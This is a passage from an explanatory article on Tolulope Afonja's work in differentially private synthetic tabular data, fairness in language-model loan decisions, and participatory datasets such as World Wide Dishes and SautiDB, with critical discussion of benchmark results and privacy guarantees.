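1. Fine-tune GPT-2 for five passes through a pseudo dataset, with ordinary training and no noise.
2. Fine-tune the result for ten passes through the private table with DP-SGD, giving the values a weight of 0.65 and the rest of the sentence 0.35.

There are two ways to make the pseudo dataset. The uniform variant keeps the private table's column names and draws every value at random from that table's categories and numerical ranges. Its rows have the right format but no relationships between columns, so a 29-year-old is as likely to have heart failure as a 71-year-old. The public variant uses an unrelated public table, such as airline passenger surveys when the private table holds hospital records.

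### Results at ε = 1

The tests treated three public tables as private: Adult (census records for predicting income), Airline (passenger satisfaction surveys) and Texas (hospital discharges). They had between about 31,000 and 104,000 training rows. The F1 scores below measure how well classifiers trained on the synthetic data performed on real data. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Where the public variant has two figures, each comes from a different public table.

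| Training data for the classifiers | Adult | Airline | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 69.9 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-2 without privacy | 68.9 | 89.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-2, direct DP fine-tuning | 27.8 | 60.5 | 55.4 |
| DP-2Stage, uniform variant | 21.2 | 68.5 | 23.5 |
| DP-2Stage, public variant | 30.4, 31.6 | 55.2, 52.5 | 74.8, 74.3 |
| DP-CTGAN, a private GAN | 42.2 | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| AIM, a marginal-based method | 59.6 | 77.3 | 84.5 |

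Afonja and colleagues report that the best DP-2Stage variant on each dataset improved on direct DP fine-tuning by 12–25 percent in F1 and 1–3 percent in histogram intersection. The F1 gains in the table are 14, 13 and 35 percent of the direct method's score, but the published range appears to be a share of the new score. The other variant did worse than direct fine-tuning every time. The gain on Adult is small compared with the variation between results, while the gain on Texas is much clearer.

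A hospital would not know in advance which variant to use. It could try both and compare the results with its real patient records, but that comparison would access the private data again and use up part of the privacy budget.

The uniform variant often predicted the private values more accurately than the public variant, but it produced less useful tables. The paper suggests that when pseudo data closely resembles the private table, later training does little to make the model learn the real correlations.

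Column order also affected the results. Earlier work without differential privacy shuffled the columns at each step, so one sentence might begin with age and the next with income. Shuffling stops the model from relying on an accidental order, but under differential privacy it also gives the model more to learn despite the noise. On Airline, turning shuffling off raised the uniform variant's F1 from 48.8 to 68.5, but without differential privacy it lowered GPT-2's score from 89.6 to 76.5. Histogram intersection was often better with shuffling, even under differential privacy.

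The reported speed-up of up to 21 times for the uniform variant appears only with shuffling on. In that setting, the uniform variant took 14 minutes to produce a synthetic Adult table, while direct fine-tuning took five hours because it kept generating malformed rows. With shuffling off, which generally gave better utility in the paper's experiments, the times were 10 and 11 minutes, respectively.

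DP-CTGAN beat both variants in F1 on Adult but was worse at preserving individual columns and the correlations between them. It is also much faster to train. Without differential privacy, CTGAN took about ten minutes and GPT-2 about two hours on the same hardware. The authors acknowledge that they did not test larger models, other ways of writing rows as text or a wide range of training settings, so the scores may understate what a language model could do.

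### What the guarantee covers

Both variants treat column names as public, which is usually reasonable because a column name like "diagnosis" does not identify anyone. Ranges and categories taken from the private table are riskier. Suppose the longest stay in the hospital's table is 212 nights and the next longest is 90. The uniform variant's pseudo dataset would include stays of up to 212 nights, but only up to 90 if that patient were removed from the table. Stage one adds no noise to hide this difference. A diagnosis that only one patient has would also appear in the list of categories.

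The stated ε = 1 therefore covers only the second stage. Afonja and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, and recommend using a little of the privacy budget to calculate the ranges. The private GANs in their comparison set aside ε = 0.1 to prepare numerical columns, so the uniform variant had a small advantage over them. A hospital could avoid the problem by taking its ranges from outside the table, such as ages from 0 to 120 and all diagnoses in a standard medical list.

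The public variant keeps the full privacy guarantee if its first-stage data really is public. But it starts without knowing the private table's columns and values, and must learn them despite the noise added for privacy. Its success also depends on which public table is used. Neither public table improved F1 on Airline, and the authors do not yet know which properties make a public table helpful.

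The guarantee applies to each row, but a patient may have several rows. Nnona (2026), in *CoRTeC*, notes that the ε for a row must be multiplied by the largest number of rows anyone contributes to get the ε for a person. In a table of hospital stays with a limit of five stays per patient, ε = 1 per row would become ε = 5 per patient. The guarantee also does not cover GPT-2's original training text, so differential privacy in the second stage cannot protect a record that was already in that text.

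### Comparison with marginal-based methods

In the DP-2Stage paper's appendix, AIM, which chooses step by step which marginals to measure, beat DP-2Stage in F1 on all three datasets. AIM did worse on other measures for Airline, where its histogram intersection was 68 percent, compared with 90 to 93 percent for the DP-2Stage variants. The authors attribute this to the table's 19 numerical columns. Marginal-based methods have to sort numbers into bins, which loses precision, and Chen, Kerkouche and colleagues suspected the same problem in their gene data. An analyst studying the length of delays would need exact values, though a classifier predicting satisfaction may not.

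Other comparisons also favor AIM. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that AIM and a similar method, PrivMRF, produced the most useful data but were slow. They excluded language models because their training on extensive public data could bias the comparison. Like the uniform variant, they treat the possible values of each column as public, though their example is census data whose categories are already published.

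Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?*, tested whether a larger language model could help without fine-tuning. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro invent rows from the column names, then used those rows as public data in several private methods. One combination beat every other method they had tried, but it did so even when they replaced Gemini's rows with uniformly random ones, so the improvement came from the private method, not the language model. They also criticize papers on private fine-tuning for often leaving out the strongest alternatives. *DP-2Stage* avoids this omission by including results for AIM.

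The benchmarks may make AIM look better than it is. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026) argue that popular tables such as Adult mostly contain simple relationships, which marginals of two or three columns capture well. Some patterns appear only across many columns together, and the number of marginals needed to describe them grows exponentially. In one artificial test, the correct label depended on whether the number of positive features, out of five, was even or odd. At ε = 1, every marginal-based method they tried did no better than guessing.

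Their own method, Tab-PE, starts with random rows. Each private record votes for the candidate row most like it. The program adds noise to the votes, keeps the rows with the most votes, and makes small random changes to them. After 15 to 20 rounds, the candidates resemble the private data. Because each vote is based on whole rows, Tab-PE can capture patterns across many columns. It scored 0.8 on the five-feature test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tables with complex relationships, it was up to 10 percent more accurate than the best competing methods, and in a speed test it ran 28 times faster than AIM. On the standard tables, it was about 1 percent less accurate than AIM. It needs no language model, but by default it also assumes that numerical ranges and the share of each class are known.

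*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) likewise concludes that methods like AIM have an advantage mainly because the benchmarks contain few correlations, and that neural networks compete well on more densely correlated data. The network it proposes learns from noisy marginals instead of noisy gradients, so its success does not show that DP-2Stage would do well on such data.

More recent work uses language models differently. In *Creation begins with understanding*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a program that generates the table, using summaries of how the columns depend on each other instead of the records. They assess privacy by experiment. Nnona uses the whole privacy budget on a file of noisy counts, which either a statistical program or an unmodified language model can turn into rows. At ε = 2 on the Adult dataset, classifiers trained on rows made without a language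 model did almost as well as those trained on a real sample of the same size. Most of the synthetic data's usefulness came from the counts and from a step that selects rows to match them, while the language model added what it could infer from the column names.

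## Privacy as one part of trustworthy machine learning

A model can satisfy differential privacy and still be unfit to use. Suppose a bank in Accra trains a model on past loan applications to decide new ones. The bank would have to check several properties before relying on the model, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

| Property | What the bank needs to know | Example of a failure |
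|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Can someone learn about a past applicant from the model? | A neighbor finds out that a trader once defaulted |
| Security | Can an outsider steal, copy or tamper with the model? | A rival copies it by sending thousands of invented applications |
| Fairness | Do different groups get equal treatment? | It approves 80 percent of men who would repay, but 60 percent of such women |
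| Robustness | Do decisions survive small or deliberate changes to the input? | The answer changes when a clerk writes "4 years" instead of "48 months" |
| Reliability | Are the predictions accurate enough, and does the bank know when they are not? | It keeps approving farmers' loans in a drought, and many default |

If the bank's loan officers used to turn down many women who would have repaid, a model that learned from their decisions would probably do the same. Training it with ε = 1 would not prevent this, because the pattern comes from thousands of records and not from any one person's. A model that refuses everybody reveals nothing about past applicants and treats men and women alike, but it is useless to the bank.

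Fairness also has several definitions, which can conflict. Statistical parity requires the bank to approve the same share of men and women. Equality of opportunity requires the same approval rate only among those who would repay. If men and women repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model satisfies equality of opportunity but violates statistical parity.

### Afonja's argument

Afonja told Kliebenstein that she chose her field because AI reflects and worsens bias, and people therefore need protection, proofs, robustness guarantees and realistic expectations. She added that Africans should lead in developing tools for their own societies, and will be at a disadvantage if they don't build the skills.

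She gives reasons for only some of this. She said language models do badly on African languages because their training data lacks them, which supports the claim that AI reflects existing inequalities. She gives no reason for her claim that AI makes bias worse. The attack on speaker recognition that she described is a reason to want robustness guarantees. But she doesn't explain how a proof would reduce bias, and a proof of privacy would not have helped the women in Accra.

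Her case for African participation is more developed. She argues that if developers elsewhere leave out African languages, the people who speak them have the most reason to fix the problem. She also cites Ubenwa, an African company that uses AI to detect asphyxia in newborns. This example shows that African developers can build useful tools, but it doesn't show that skills are the main obstacle. In an earlier interview, AI4D's *What are you working on at the moment?*, she called funding a very big struggle for communities like hers.

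In her Indaba essay, Afonja writes that AI is not a "magic fix" and won't end corruption or repair broken systems. She thinks AI can help with transparency, decisions and planning, and mentions a system that draws up hospital staff rosters. The essay gives examples but no measurements; those are in her joint papers.

### Language models as loan officers

In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues had ten open language models decide loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Afonja is one of three equal first authors of the paper, published at EMNLP, a language processing conference. Eight models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, both from 2024. The other two were FinMA models, fine-tuned for financial tasks.

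The team wrote each application in several formats, including JSON, a standard data format; the "age is 32, sex is female" style of *DP-2Stage*; and an ordinary English sentence about a 32-year-old woman seeking a loan for her education. The prompts contained between zero and eight solved examples, balanced between men and women. For comparison, the team trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 80 percent of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

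None of the ten models beat logistic regression with JSON and no examples. On the German data, none did better than a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. Other formats produced a few modest wins over logistic regression, although the paper's conclusion reports none. Adding examples raised F1 by 4.9 to 59.6 percent.

The table shows the gap in equality of opportunity for some of the models, using JSON and no examples. A gap of 0.16 means the approval rate for qualified men was 16 percentage points higher than for qualified women.

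| | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Random guessing | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |

The gaps are weak evidence that any particular model is biased against women. Random guessing, shown in the last row, cannot favor men, yet its gaps in Germany and the United States were more than twice as large as any language model's. The test sets had only about 120 to 290 applicants, most of them men, so a few decisions about women could change the result considerably. Llama 3 8B may look perfectly fair only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer, as the paper reports the models often did.

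Azime and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on financial data could amplify historical gender bias. The evidence for this is weak because the other FinMA model had smaller gaps, and the team did not test the model that FinMA's developers started from.

Examples in the prompt improved accuracy but did not reliably improve fairness. With eight examples, the fairness gap exceeded 0.10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data. The examples also raise a privacy problem that the paper doesn't examine. If a bank uses past applicants as examples, it gives their records to the model with every new decision. DP-SGD protects only the records used in training.

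The paper recommends that lenders keep a well-tested tabular model as a baseline, test the language model with several formats, and use its output only as decision support until it beats the baseline on both accuracy and fairness. This advice fits Afonja's call for realistic expectations, although it relies on testing rather than proofs. The paper's scores are a poor guide to today's much stronger models, but a bank could run the same tests on those models.

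### How differential privacy can widen a gap

A privacy guarantee can make a model less fair. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups. A gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than without differential privacy.

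The noise is part of the cause. Imagine a training batch of 95 men and 5 women, with a clipping length of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the men's gradients all point the same way, they can add up to 95, or nine and a half times the noise's standard deviation. A change supported only by the women's gradients can add up to at most 5, or half the standard deviation. Clipping can make this worse. A model trained on few women tends to make larger errors on them, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more.

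*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives both effects mathematically and adds that groups differ in the size of the features the model has to learn. Being in the majority therefore does not always protect a group from losing more accuracy than others. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work in which an over-represented group lost more accuracy because its gradients were larger.

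Their own experiments covered six datasets at ε = 5. Overall accuracy fell on all six, and the accuracy gap between groups grew significantly on four. Checking only accuracy would have missed another disparity. In a test of predicting who has a job, the accuracy gap between people with and without difficulty seeing did not grow, but the gap in how well the private model ranked people with jobs above people without them did.

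Synthetic data has the same problem. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three private generators. Some increased small groups' share of the synthetic data and others reduced it. Either way, classifiers trained on the data lost more accuracy on the small groups.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Tuning the training settings for the private model.** Earlier work suggested that the problem arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues found that retuning narrowed the accuracy gap on three of their six datasets and removed the harm from differential privacy on one. Each trial also uses up some of the privacy budget.
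- **Scaling every gradient by the same factor.** Ordinary clipping shortens only the long gradients, which changes the direction of their total. Uniform scaling preserves that direction. It improved the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets, but rarely made anything worse.
- **Setting a different clipping length for each group, or adding a fairness constraint.** The methods of this kind that Demelius and colleagues review require the developer to know each person's group during training, so the bank would have to use sensitive information to protect the people it describes.

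Privacy risk can also be uneven. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well membership attacks worked on each record in a set of handwritten digits, then compared the ten digits as groups. The attacker's advantage differed by 4.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups with ordinary training, and by 3.5 with DP-SGD. Audits based on average behavior had found smaller gaps and no improvement from DP-SGD.

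Yang and colleagues also found that groups with longer gradients leaked more, and they reduced the disparity by adapting the clipping length to each group. This remedy could conflict with attempts to equalize accuracy, because a stricter limit on a group's gradients lowers its exposure but also discards more of what the model could learn from that group.

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) proposes judging a privacy budget by the burdens it places on different groups. In the gene expression study Afonja co-wrote, such a check would have drawn attention to the three rare leukemias.

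### World Wide Dishes

The noise would harm a small group less if the training data contained more of its members. World Wide Dishes was an attempt to collect data from people whom large datasets tend to miss, though it was about food and did not involve differential privacy. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and Afonja is the third of the paper's 14 authors.

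In April and May 2024, volunteers described dishes from their own cultures on a website, giving ingredients, customs and sometimes a photograph. Community ambassadors spread the link through social networks, and the team designed the site to work on slow mobile connections. The volunteers contributed 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. According to a companion paper, *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), the organizers would not have known to ask about details such as utensils without the contributors' input.

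The names of 462 of the dishes did not appear in World Cuisines, a larger dataset drawn from Wikipedia and Wikimedia, though spelling differences may inflate that number. World Cuisines had ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for pottage, a category in which the volunteers described three distinct Nigerian dishes.

The team then used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of dishes from five African countries and the United States. Reviewers from each country judged the images.

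| Country | Correct dish, DALL-E 3 | Rated disturbing, average of all three generators |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83% | 3.1% |
| South Africa | 54% | 4.6% |
| Kenya | 39% | 8.1% |
| Algeria | 29% | 6.8% |
| Nigeria | 16% | 31.5% |
| Cameroon | 15% | 10.5% |

When the generators failed on African dishes, they often produced a generic stew with random vegetables. They sometimes put the food in a rustic clay bowl that no one would use for it. Some dishes had only one reviewer, and each country had different reviewers, so small differences between countries mean little, but the difference in accuracy between the United States and the African countries is too large to dismiss for that reason.

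An automated test, which scored how closely the images matched words such as "cheap" and "fine dining", gave poor results for both Africa and North America, even though American reviewers had mostly approved of the images of their food. This supports Afonja's claim that Africans need to judge AI tools themselves. A developer who had never eaten a Cameroonian dish could easily accept a wrong picture of it, and the automated score could not have reliably replaced a Cameroonian reviewer.

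### Voices in SautiDB

Voice recordings put contributors at more risk than descriptions of dishes do. According to AIhub, half of Afonja's doctoral research is on private tables and the other half is on models for African-accented English. *Learning Nigerian accent embeddings from speech* (Afonja, Mudele and colleagues, 2021) introduced SautiDB-Naija, which contains 919 recordings of people reading English sentences aloud. The speakers' first languages include Yoruba, Igbo, Edo, Efik-Ibibio and Igala. A larger Google collection of Nigerian English already existed, but it had no accent labels.

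The team trained a model to tell Edo, Yoruba and Igbo accents apart. It was right 70 percent of the time on speakers it had not heard before, compared with 27 percent for a version without this training. The team left out the other accents because they had too few speakers, so the experiment excluded the people whom speech datasets most often miss.

The project was meant to let students hear online lessons in a familiar accent. The team published the recordings, 59 minutes in total, under an open license that let others use them for different purposes. *Advancing African-Accented Speech Recognition* (2023) used them to test speech-to-text methods.

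The tension between representation and exposure follows from how the SautiDB dataset works, although Afonja does not appear to have discussed it herself and the SautiDB paper does not mention privacy. People with Igala accents have to contribute recordings for speech technology to work for them. Once the recordings are public, anyone who knows a speaker can find out that they took part by listening, without a membership attack. The accent may also reveal the speaker's ethnic group. Differential privacy could limit what a model trained on the recordings reveals, but it can't protect recordings that anyone can download.

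A team could instead keep the recordings private and release only a model trained with DP-SGD. The noise DP-SGD adds would hurt the model's performance most on the accents with the fewest speakers. Recruiting more Igala speakers would help with both problems, since each person would stand out less and the model would learn more about what their speech has in common. But more people would have to trust the team with recordings of their voices.

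### Consent, purpose and power

Critics of purely technical privacy measures object that they limit what an attacker can infer but do not address whether people agreed to the use of their data, what it is used for or who controls it. The bank in Accra could train a generator on its loan applications with ε = 1 and sell the synthetic table to an advertiser. The advertiser could not confidently tell who had applied. But the applicants gave their details to get a loan, and the bank never asked them about advertising, so they could not refuse and would get none of the money.

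Magomere and colleagues make a similar criticism of participatory projects, including their own. Citing work by Abeba Birhane and others, they warn that researchers can extract valuable data from communities that then have little power over its use. All their contributors were volunteers who gave informed consent, and the team supported discussions with them about the dataset's purpose. The team acknowledges that this was not enough to solve the problem and hopes to pay contributors if the project grows.

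Formal guarantees offer protection that consent can't. An applicant who signs a consent form can't foresee what an attacker might work out from a model years later, and a promise about purpose is hard to enforce once the bank has handed over a file. The mathematical limit holds no matter who has the file or what they want it for. It also gives outsiders a specific claim to test, unlike a general promise to respect privacy. But it doesn't replace consent, so a small ε doesn't excuse a bank from asking applicants for permission.

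Afonja told Kliebenstein that she hopes to build "socially aware" tools that take account of the context in which people use them. A bank could use her formal work to estimate how much a synthetic table might reveal about an applicant, but that work does not address who should decide whether the bank may sell the table.
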